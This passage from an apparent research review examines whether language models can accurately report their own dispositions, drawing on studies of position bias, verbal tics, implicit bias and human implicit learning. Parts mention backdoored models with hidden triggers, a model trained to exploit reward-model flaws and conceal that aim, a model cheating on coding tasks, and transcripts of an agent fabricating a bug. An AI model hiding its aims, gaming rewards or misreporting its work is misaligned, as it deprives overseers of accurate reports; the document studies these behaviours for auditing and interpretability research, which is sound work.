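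They also tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour. The models had to learn how much more often they endorse a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", which varies a good deal between models. The training examples gave a few questions, asked how many out of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes", and supplied the measured figure.

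On types of question left out of training, training raised the correlation between Llama's predictions of its own gap and its behaviour from .46 to .93. But it also changed the gap itself, by an average of .27 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the new predictions correlated at only .74 with Llama's behaviour before training. Qwen's gap changed less, by .12, and its new predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (.95) than with its new behaviour (.85). By these figures, Qwen describes its earlier self more than Llama does, though Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Gemma hardly changed, and its predictions fitted both versions about equally well.

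An auditor who trains a model to describe itself therefore has to measure its behaviour again afterwards. Accuracy also rose only on some evaluations and for some models. Part of the rise came from the models' behaviour becoming more typical of AI models in general, and so easier to predict without any self-knowledge.

### Is a rate stored anywhere?

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, the network's activity already contains much of what it is about to write, such as the second word of its answer, and training can teach the model to report that information. But they argue that a rate across many situations exists only as the effect of the weights on many prompts, so no single forward pass (one run of the network over a text) represents it. Training could then only add a memorised link from a type of question to a number,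 which would explain why the gains are narrow.

Their other fine-tuning experiment supports this. Using a method from *Looking Inward*, they trained models to predict features of their next response. Llama's accuracy on new types of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for predicting its own rates only rose from .18 to .19. The original experiments with this method found a similar limit, since models often failed to predict properties of long responses. Even after training, a model in those experiments predicted whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway it no better than other models did.

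Taken literally, the argument also rules out reports of risk-seeking. Risk-seeking is a matter of how often a model gambles across situations, which no single lottery question can show, yet the fine-tuned Gemma models reported it every time. Plunkett and colleagues' models are harder for the argument to explain, because they reported graded preferences with moderate accuracy before anyone had trained them to report anything.

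A model may be able to report a habit without representing how often it occurs, as long as the forward pass contains the habit's cause. The nearly constant push that Atticus Wang and colleagues found in their adapters would be such a cause, since it would still be there when someone asked the model about itself. A tendency to give in to pushback more often on law questions than on chemistry questions may have no such cause. It might come from how well the model remembers each fact and how sure it is of each answer, with nothing in the network that represents the overall tendency.

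Questions about risk test whether a model can report one overall level, while Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure whether it can report how its behavior differs between conditions. A model that could report that it caved 40% of the time, but not in which subjects, would score zero. Direct self-reports also got the levels wrong, underestimating the rates by 19 points on average.

### Which way does the model lean?

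Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. Researchers measure it by showing the same options in different orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of whether models favour their own writing, found that order alone decided about 40% of the paired choices in the four combinations of model and task that allowed the check. The study also shows that position bias can be mistaken for a preference about content. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons that involved its own product descriptions, against 26% of the others. That lowered its own descriptions' win rate from 83% to 63%, so it looked as if the model disliked its own writing.

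A model can't reliably report the direction of its position bias by guessing from what is generally true of language models. In *PerSo* (2026), models compared two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve of the 15 models were fairly balanced, choosing the first in 45% to 58% of comparisons. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models (V3.1 and V3.2), chose the second in 60% to 65.5%. If researchers asked these three models and one that leans the other way which position they favour, a shared belief that AI systems prefer whatever comes first could not explain accurate reports from all of them.

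The direction of position bias can also change within one model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes a model that leaned slightly towards the second of two statements in one political science study and hardly at all in another, although its documentation describes a lean towards the first. Reversing the order changed its choice for nearly 9% of pairs in both studies. Ordinary randomness doesn't explain this, since repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. So the model would have been wrong about its bias in these studies even if it had accurately repeated its documentation.

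In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position mattered mainly when the two options were close in value. If the same holds for the shopping assistant, its 62% would depend on which pairs the tester chose. It might rise to 70% with many near ties and fall to 51% with obvious winners. A model could more usefully report that order affects its choice when the options are hard to separate. But anyone who knows a little about judging could say the same, so this report would need the same comparison with other models.

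Position bias may come from training that never mentions order. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds it in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and argues that they could pass it on. A model that picked up the bias this way would have learned it without seeing it stated. Research on position bias mostly measures its size, and there seems to be no published test of whether models know about their own. Researchers could run one by fine-tuning one copy of a model to pick the first option 62% of the time and another to pick it 95% of the time, then asking both what they had learned. If only the second answered correctly, the first model's habit would have been too weak for it to report. If neither did, the more likely explanation would be that the model doesn't connect favouring a position with any description it could give.

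### Words that a model uses too often

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Examples include routine praise for the user's question, a stock closing offer and favourite words such as "delve" and "intricate". Unlike a bias towards the first option, each use of a tic is visible in the text. But a reader can't tell from one use that a model overuses "intricate", because it may be the right word for that sentence. Wu and colleagues therefore require repeated observations and a comparison with human writing that serves the same purpose.

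Detecting a language model's verbal habits can take a lot of text. Kobak and colleagues tracked vocabulary in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024, but the estimate doesn't show which abstracts they were. Juzek and Ward identified 21 overused words by comparing human abstracts with ones GPT-3.5 had written. They suspect that training on human preferences contributed to the overuse, though they couldn't establish the mechanism.

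These studies count words in text, so they can't show whether the models could name their tics. Even a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because a model that says it overuses "delve" may be repeating complaints about ChatGPT in its training data. This second-hand information also goes out of date quickly. Most published counts cover earlier generations of models, and Wu and colleagues record that Xiaomi replaced its newest model after three days with a less repetitive version under the same name. To test for first-hand knowledge, researchers would need to ask two models with different tics and check that each one's answer fits its own writing better than the other's.

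A tic can show up within one long conversation, but a model that noticed it by rereading its replies would not be self-reporting in the sense used here.

### Social bias that explicit tests miss

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a method psychologists use on people who hold egalitarian beliefs but still associate some groups with negative things. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the words that stereotypes attach to each, and $N(s,X)$ is the number of words from $X$ that the model gave to $s$, the score is

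$$\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1.$$

In one typical response, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities, and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences, so the score is $5/7+5/7-1\approx 0.43$. An even split would score 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one would score 1. GPT-4 also gave all eight positive words, such as "joyful", to "white" and all eight negative words, such as "agony", to "black". Averaged over many prompts, the eight models in the study, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, showed such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

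The researchers then tested whether similar biases appeared in decisions. They had a model write short profiles of a black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. Either recommendation could be reasonable on its own, but GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Like the preference for the first product, this habit is visible only in the aggregate.

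GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard benchmarks. Given ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Those questions are about the people in the scenario, not GPT-4 itself, so the answers are not false self-reports. A model can reject a stereotype in general and still be unable to report that it follows the stereotype when assigning jobs to people.

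Blandfort and Pawar's favouritism test comes closer to measuring that knowledge. When models saw only a description of the decisions, their predictions of which groups they would favour had a correlation of −.11 with their actual favouritism. When they saw the exact items, the correlation was .26, the same as when they predicted for AI agents in general. They could evidently work out some of the pattern from the items, but they couldn't state it in advance.

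A list of words is unusual because it puts many small decisions into one answer, where the pattern is visible. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT took the word test and, when prompted to question its answer, pointed out the bias in its own associations. This is useful to an auditor, but here too the model was reading its own output.

A model's general statement about its social bias might be true of one task and false of another. The models Bai and colleagues tested tended to put men in charge of career workshops, while *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. The way a model answers can also matter, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowers the bias in some cases.

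### Grammar and the probability of a sentence

A model's probability of writing one sentence instead of another is also a rate that no single output reveals. Researchers can read it from an open model directly, which gives them an exact standard for checking the model's reports. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. For a pair $S_1$ and $S_2$, they measured the model's own preference as

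$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

They also asked 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, which of two sentences was better English, or whether a single sentence was acceptable. When a question showed both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results, so that a bias towards the first option wouldn't count as a judgement about grammar.

Models did well on both measures, but their stated judgements often disagreed with their probabilities. Agreement between the two, after allowing for chance, was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether a model's stated judgements predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted another model's. Some of the models compared had been trained in the same way from different random starting weights. A model's stated judgements predicted the probabilities of these close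 relatives about as well as its own, and the more alike two models were, the better one's judgements predicted the other's probabilities. A second experiment, on which word is likely to come next, also found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own probabilities.

This is a stricter test than a comparison with models in general, because two models that share nearly all their training should also share nearly all the knowledge that comes from it. It also bears on the single-pass argument. A model computes a probability for each next word as it reads a sentence in its prompt, so the pass that produces its judgement of the sentence also computes much of the relevant information, although the probabilities shift with the surrounding text. The models' judgements still showed no sign of drawing on their own probabilities in particular. Having the information in the forward pass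 was evidently not enough for these models, which had no training in self-prediction. Binder's results suggest that such training might enable models to use it.

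## What people learn but cannot put into words

People also judge sentences by rules they can't state. English speakers hear at once that "the red big ball" is wrong, but few can say which rule it breaks. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people are unable to put such knowledge into words or researchers have just asked about it in the wrong way. Likewise, a model that acts on a disposition it doesn't report may be unable to report it, or may have been asked in the wrong way.

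The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote his claim that "we can know more than we can tell". They take it to mean that people can perform skills they can't describe and make fine distinctions without being able to say which cues they use. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on speed, without knowing any formula for the curve, and learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride. Psychologists have tested both the idea that people can learn a skill without being able to describe it and the idea that a description isn't enough to teach the skill.

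### A grammar made of letters

Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967. He had people memorize strings of letters generated by a small finite-state grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to end spells out a grammatical string, such as MVT or MTTTVT. The learners then sorted 44 new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. They got 79% right, where guessing would average 50%, yet they couldn't report the rules. Reber concluded that they had worked out the rules unconsciously.

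Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argue that a failure to report isn't enough to support this conclusion. They set two requirements for any claim that people have learned something unconsciously:

- **Information criterion.** The test of awareness must ask for the information that actually improved performance. Someone who learned one thing and is asked about another will look unaware of what they learned.
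- **Sensitivity criterion.** The test must pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge. Since that is hard to prove, a researcher can instead make the test at least as sensitive as the measure of performance, for example by giving people the same cues in both.

Reber's experiment may fail the first requirement, because people can do well on his test without knowing any rules. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) showed that knowing which pairs of letters occur in the training strings is enough to explain typical scores. When trained people rated the familiarity of letter pairs, only 3 of the 25 old pairs scored lower than any new pair. People were fairly good at rejecting strings that contained an illegal pair, but very poor at rejecting strings made of legal pairs in illegal places. Someone who had learned the whole grammar should have rejected both. A person who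 knows only that MT is common and XT never occurs could say so, but would have little to say if an experimenter asked for the rules.

The evidence doesn't rule out some learning of abstract rules. Shanks and St. John describe an experiment in which people studied letter strings and then judged sequences of tones built on the same grammar. They did better than chance, even though remembering letter pairs could not have helped them with tones. But studying the letters added only about five percentage points.

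The second requirement concerns how people are asked. Recalling an item without cues is harder than recognizing it, and recognition tests detect items that free recall misses, but not the reverse. Perruchet and colleagues note in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* that researchers who say some knowledge is always inaccessible typically rely on tests like recall, while their critics rely on tests like recognition. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of test.

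Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, used a test that fell between free description and sorting whole strings. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers accounted for how well the same people sorted whole strings, whereas their free descriptions contained less of what they knew. By one analysis, this test was even more sensitive than the sorting task.

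Researchers can also test a description by giving it to someone else to use. In an experiment by Mathews and colleagues, which Shanks and St. John review, learners stopped from time to time to tell an imaginary partner how to spot grammatical strings. Real people who were given these instructions did worse than the learners who wrote them, so the learners knew something that their instructions left out. Hewitt and colleagues ran a similar test by using a model's description of a new word as a prompt.

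Reber's side has a good reply to the recognition tests. People may choose the correct next letter because it feels right, in which case the test measures the unconscious knowledge it was supposed to exclude. Shanks and St. John think this is unlikely when people have plenty of time to reflect, but they admit they are assuming, perhaps wrongly, that only conscious knowledge affects the answer. They also point out that if recognition tests don't count, researchers are left with free description, which is too insensitive to show that anything is unconscious.

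In 1999, Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner proposed an account of what makes knowledge explicit. On their view, a state of knowledge has several parts, each of which can be represented or merely taken for granted. A person who accepts the string MTTV as grammatical might represent only a property, such as "fits". They might also represent that this string is the one that fits, or that it is a fact that it fits. Their knowledge is fully explicit only when they also represent that they know this fact, as opposed to guessing it. Someone can therefore judge correctly and still believe they are guessing. The account concerns how people represent their knowledge to themselves, not how much they can say about it.

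### Practice and instruction

Psychologists have studied skills like that of Polanyi's cyclist with control tasks, in which people learn to manage a simulated system such as a sugar factory. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three such experiments. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control of the systems.

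Hayes and Broadbent (1988) used a version that shows how small a change can separate skill from description. People typed an attitude to a computer "person", on a scale of 12 steps from very unfriendly to loving, and tried to make it friendly. The computer's reply on trial $t$ was

$$O_t = I_t - 2 + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad O_t = I_{t-1} - 2 + r,$$

where $I_t$ is what the person typed on that trial and $r$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ at random. In the first version, the reply depends on what the person has just typed, and in the second on what they typed the time before. People learned both, but they could describe the first accurately and the second very poorly.

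Hayes and Broadbent attributed learning in the delayed version to a separate unconscious system, and reported that a distracting second task affected the two versions in opposite ways. Green and Shanks couldn't reproduce that result, according to Shanks and St. John. The difference in people's descriptions can be explained without a second system, since the delayed rule relates two events with another event in between and is harder to notice. The questions may also cover situations people have rarely or never seen. Someone who controls a factory well keeps it close to the target, so they might fail questions about its other states.

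Nissen and Bullemer (1987) introduced another task, in which people press a key for each position where a light appears, as fast as they can, and don't know that the positions follow a repeating sequence. According to Frensch and Miner (1994), people slowed down when a random sequence replaced the repeating one, so they had learned something about it. But when asked to recall the sequence or predict the next position, they didn't necessarily show that they knew it. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory for events, also learned the sequence.

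People can get faster at a task with much less knowledge than researchers ask them to report. In a related experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, the positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials of each set determined the position on the seventh. People became faster over 4,608 of these seventh trials, but none could state any of the rules. Shanks and St. John analyzed the sequences and found that the sixth position alone helped predict the seventh. After one particular sixth position, two of the four possible positions were twice as likely as the other two. Someone who had noticed only this would have responded faster, but Lewicki's group counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence. The awareness test also lacked the screen, keys and rhythm of the task, so it provided far fewer cues.

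After reviewing these and other tasks, Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in any of them. Twenty years later, Ben Newell and David Shanks made a similar case against unconscious influences on decisions in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They asked that tests of awareness be reliable, relevant to the behaviour, sensitive, and given as soon as possible after the decision, and argued that many famous findings rested on tests that didn't meet these criteria. These researchers don't claim that people can describe everything they know. Shanks and St. John accept that people's performance can differ from their verbal reports, but think this is an interesting fact about reports that has little to do with consciousness.

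### Reasons that a stranger could have given

The learners in these experiments mostly had little to say, whereas Nisbett and Wilson studied people who explain their behaviour fluently but wrongly. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

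This is the human version of a position bias, but the denials are hard to interpret. We can detect the effect only across the group. Even if position had no influence, about a quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair, so we can't show that any one person's denial is false. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

In another study, they had 81 students memorize pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students talked about their mother's washing or the look of the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could remember them. When someone suggested that the words had affected their answers, about a third agreed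 that they probably had. For some words, more than twice as many students claimed to have been influenced as the pairs could have affected.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by looking up the actual cause. If so, someone who only hears about the situation should explain the behaviour equally well. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file on a job applicant and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then rated how far each detail had affected their judgements. Observers who hadn't read the file estimated the same effects from one-line descriptions.

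| Judgement | Women's reports with observers' guesses | Women's reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The women were right about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to matter, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

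The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. If we treat them as an ordinary sample, a correlation of .11 is compatible with any true value from about −.86 to .90. The averages also hide what an individual woman knew about herself, such as an unusual dislike of clumsiness. Since each woman read only one version of the file, she had to imagine how she would have judged the other. The critique *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the article reviewed earlier work selectively, that people may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, and that their agreement with observers is poor evidence that they lacked access to their own mental processes. For example, an observer can guess that a man dislikes the stranger who hit him, but the man may still know it directly.

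The evidence is better that people can report how they weigh factors in a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson discuss earlier studies that used regression to estimate the weights behind the judgements of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, most of which found some agreement with the weights these professionals reported. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the professionals were reciting what they had learned in training, and suggested asking them about the average colleague as a control. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, examines people's choices between options with several attributes, and is the source of the .80 that Plunkett and colleagues give as the best result for people. Human studies evidently don't support a blanket claim that people can't report how they make decisions, and the results depend heavily on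 the method.

### How far models fail in the same way

Models seem to show much the same gap between recognition and recall. An auditor who asks a backdoored model to name a trigger that is absent from the prompt creates the same mismatch as Lewicki's group did. By the sensitivity criterion, the model's failure to name the trigger doesn't show that it lacks reportable knowledge of it. A matched test would include the trigger in the prompt, so an auditor who hasn't found the trigger can't run one.

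The causes probably differ between people and models, though. Shanks and St. John expect that a person given enough cues could recall the missing knowledge. A model may have no link from behaviour to trigger, in which case a cue helps only by supplying the answer.

The information criterion needs little change to apply to models. Like Reber's learners, a model may have learned something other than what researchers meant to teach it, so researchers should compare its report with its measured behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues do this, but under Shen and colleagues' overlap score, a model fails if it names a working trigger that nobody planted.

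Nisbett and Wilson's stricter definition of awareness is the same test as the generic baseline, and models often fail it, as the women in the job study did. Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that people would overlook causes such as order and position when explaining their choices, because it seems absurd that a nightgown's place on a table would affect its quality. Risk-seeking, by contrast, is a reason people commonly give for taking a gamble. But a model learns its theories about the causes of behavior from its training text, which may include papers on position bias in language models, so it might report a bias that a shopper would deny.

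Models sometimes do better than people at naming an unlikely cause. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when pressed. Some people first saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, mostly picked the planted trigger over the decoy. However, it wrote its reasoning before it answered, while Maier's subjects explained themselves afterwards.

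The comparison between people and models fits less well for practice. More training on choices eventually made the reports of Atkinson and colleagues' largest Qwen3 model accurate, whereas practice didn't improve the reports of Berry and Broadbent's subjects, though they may have needed more of it. Instruction helped people answer questions about the task but not perform it better, while the model that had only read descriptions of the chatbot Pangolin could act as Pangolin.

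### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers can run experiments on models that would settle many of the disputes about human learning if they could be run on people. They have a record of the fine-tuning examples, whereas nobody knows everything Reber's learners had read before they came to the laboratory. They can also rule out the possibility that a model describing its own habits is only repeating common sense, either by training a second copy on the opposite habit or, like Plunkett and colleagues, by making the preferences random. But knowing the examples doesn't show researchers what the model learned from them, so the information criterion is still not trivial to meet.

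Asking people during learning whether they have noticed a connection draws their attention to it. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment with paired pictures in which people seemed aware of 18% of the pairings on a later recognition test, and of 77% if they had also answered questions during learning. They therefore recommend asking afterwards, though by then people may have forgotten. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by saving a copy at any point in training and questioning the copy, which leaves the original unaffected.

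A person who sweats at a tone may notice the sweating and infer that the tone predicts a shock, without having known this before. Shanks and St. John describe this possibility as difficult to rule out. With a language model, asking each question in a fresh context window rules it out, because the model cannot see its earlier responses.

Models also lack a record of having learned anything. People in Reber's experiment could remember studying MTTV, and some of what they could later report came from such memories. A model may reproduce a training example word for word, but ordinary training doesn't mark the example as something that happened to it. The closest human case may be the Korsakoff patients, who learned the sequence of lights despite their damaged memory for events. The comparison is imperfect because those patients had years of earlier memories, and because a person can forget learning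 a fact, such as that Paris is in France, and still be able to state it.

Remembering their past opinions might help people notice that they have changed, though less than one would expect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students gave their opinions on busing children to more distant schools for racial integration. A week or two later, a classmate secretly working for the researchers argued a group of like-minded students out of their position. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original answers, and warned that the researchers would check, they remembered having opposed it all along. A fine-tuned model is in a similar position, since it has no earlier version of itself for comparison.

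The part of the human argument about consciousness doesn't apply to models. Shanks and St. John treat a person's recognition of a letter pair as a sign of conscious knowledge, because people are normally conscious of what they recognize. Nobody can assume this about a model, so its recognition of a trigger or a trait shows only that the information affects its answer.

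## Candidate theories of what makes a disposition reportable

Researchers have mostly explained one kind of failed self-report at a time. The reversal curse explains why a model can't name its trigger, and late storage explains why it misreports its preference weights. A general theory would have to predict whether a model will report a disposition that nobody has asked about yet. There are six candidate explanations, and we can test each one by stating it as a condition for reportability and deriving a prediction from it.

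- Available concept: pretraining gave the model a concept that links the behaviour to words for it. Models should then report traits with common names and miss habits without one. One added vector was enough to make Gemma call itself risk-seeking.
- Salience: training changed the model enough for the change to stand out. Habits that shift a model equally far should be equally easy to report. Llama did pick out the stronger of two injections more accurately when their strengths were further apart.
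- Direction: the question runs the same way as the training examples. A model should be able to say what it does in a situation but not which situation makes it do something, just as GPT-3 couldn't get from a film back to its invented director.
- Location: the network stores the disposition before the layers that compose reports. Restricting training to early layers should make reports more accurate, as it did for Qwen3-14B.
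- Single pass: the run of the network that produces the answer contains the disposition or its cause. Models should then fail to report rates that emerge only over many prompts. Training Llama to predict its next response barely improved its predictions of its own rates.
- Generic picture: the model describes AI assistants in general, and the description happens to fit. The report should then fit other models equally well. Models' answers about AI agents in general did predict their behaviour as well as their answers about themselves.

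### A workspace made of words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic make a more ambitious proposal in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They argue that a model can report, and reason with, only a small part of its internal activity. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

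Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state disposes the model to write, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the final layer's state at that token and at later ones, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, records by how much. The researchers average this matrix over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

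$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens is the special case that leaves out $J_\ell$. Averaging removes words that the state would produce only in one particular context.

The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space, the proposed workspace, consists of the states that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the network's activity. It holds meaningful content from just over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens mostly shows the next word.

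Gurnee and colleagues then changed the contents of the J-space. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words.

For a fairer test, they derived representations of concepts without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

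The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the network changed the answer to 6. Such swaps redirected the answer on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

Other tasks use the same information without depending on the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

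In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

### Dispositions outside the workspace

If this account is right, a model could act on a disposition that never enters the J-space and be unable to report it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might become so practised that it bypasses the J-space. Position bias could also work this way, if the order of two products affects the model's choice without anything like "first" becoming active in the J-space.

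A disposition's absence from the J-space during the behaviour doesn't show that the model can't report it, because the line length entered the J-space once a question required it. But the model had the line in its prompt and could measure it. A question about position bias gives the model nothing similar to measure, so it would have to find the habit in its weights.

The researchers also used the lens on two models with deliberately trained dispositions. One had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of this model's replies, even to "What is 17 times 23?", but never showed either word for a comparison model.

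The other had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", but on other requests it showed nothing. The relevant concepts might therefore be inactive if someone asked this model about itself in a casual chat.

The lens reads these words from the network, so they are not self-reports, and they don't prove that a disposition exists. In the coding model, they were already common after it had read invented documents about cheating, before any training had rewarded it for cheating. The lens may have been detecting a topic the model had read about.

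There is better evidence that what a model would say can affect what it does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and asked it for a progress summary, without interrupting it to ask for a reflection. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before training. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

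The workspace account has a large gap as a theory of reportability. It holds that a report has to come from the J-space, but it doesn't predict which dispositions will get there. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and they can't predict which tasks will use it. The lens also detects only concepts that a single token can name, so it could miss a habit that takes a sentence to describe.

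The workspace's location doesn't fully match the evidence about which layers matter either. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly when researchers trained only the second half of its layers. Most of those layers would be inside the workspace if it covers the same share of layers in Qwen as in Claude. A preference may have to enter in the workspace's early layers, so that enough layers remain to turn it into a number.

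### Eight places where a self-report can go wrong

In an appendix to *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar list the points at which a prediction based on a self-report can fail. The examples below apply their list to the shop whose model gives generous refunds.

| Point | What happens there | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Researchers assume that one disposition governs both answer and behaviour | The shop questions an older version of the model |
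| L1 | The researcher turns an aim into a question | "Are you generous?" doesn't mention refunds |
| L2 | The model interprets the question | It takes "generous" to mean polite |
| L3 | The model draws on information about its disposition | It finds none and guesses |
| L4 | The model puts the information into an answer | Training has taught it to sound strict |
| L5 | The researcher turns the answer into a prediction | "Usually" becomes nine refunds in ten |
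| L6 | The disposition produces behaviour in a context | The shop's instructions forbid refunds that week |
| L7 | The researcher scores the behaviour | The scoring counts vouchers as refunds |

Blandfort and Pawar argue that the list is complete, because the questioning and the behaviour have only the disposition in common and the list covers every step from the disposition to the comparison. They claim only that the list includes every place where errors occur, not every mechanism that causes them. Many different mechanisms could cause a failure at L3, for example.

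In their experiments, showing a model the exact test questions largely rules out errors at L1, L2 and L5 on the tests with short exchanges, so the remaining errors there probably arise at L3 or L4. Some models' assessments of how readily they give in to users were systematically inverted, which Blandfort and Pawar read as a failure at L4. Answers that are consistently inverted must carry some information about the model's behaviour. Something similar may explain why the smaller Qwen3 models reported disliking what they chose.

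The list is more useful for wrong reports than for right ones, because an accurate report can pass the comparison without being grounded. It also doesn't help us choose among the six candidates, because most of them explain failures at L3.

### Does an accurate report need special access?

It isn't obvious that a model's correct description of itself counts as self-knowledge if any outsider could have given the same description. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept a "lightweight" form of introspection, in which a model accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Their example concerns sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words. A Gemini model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its temperature was high or low.

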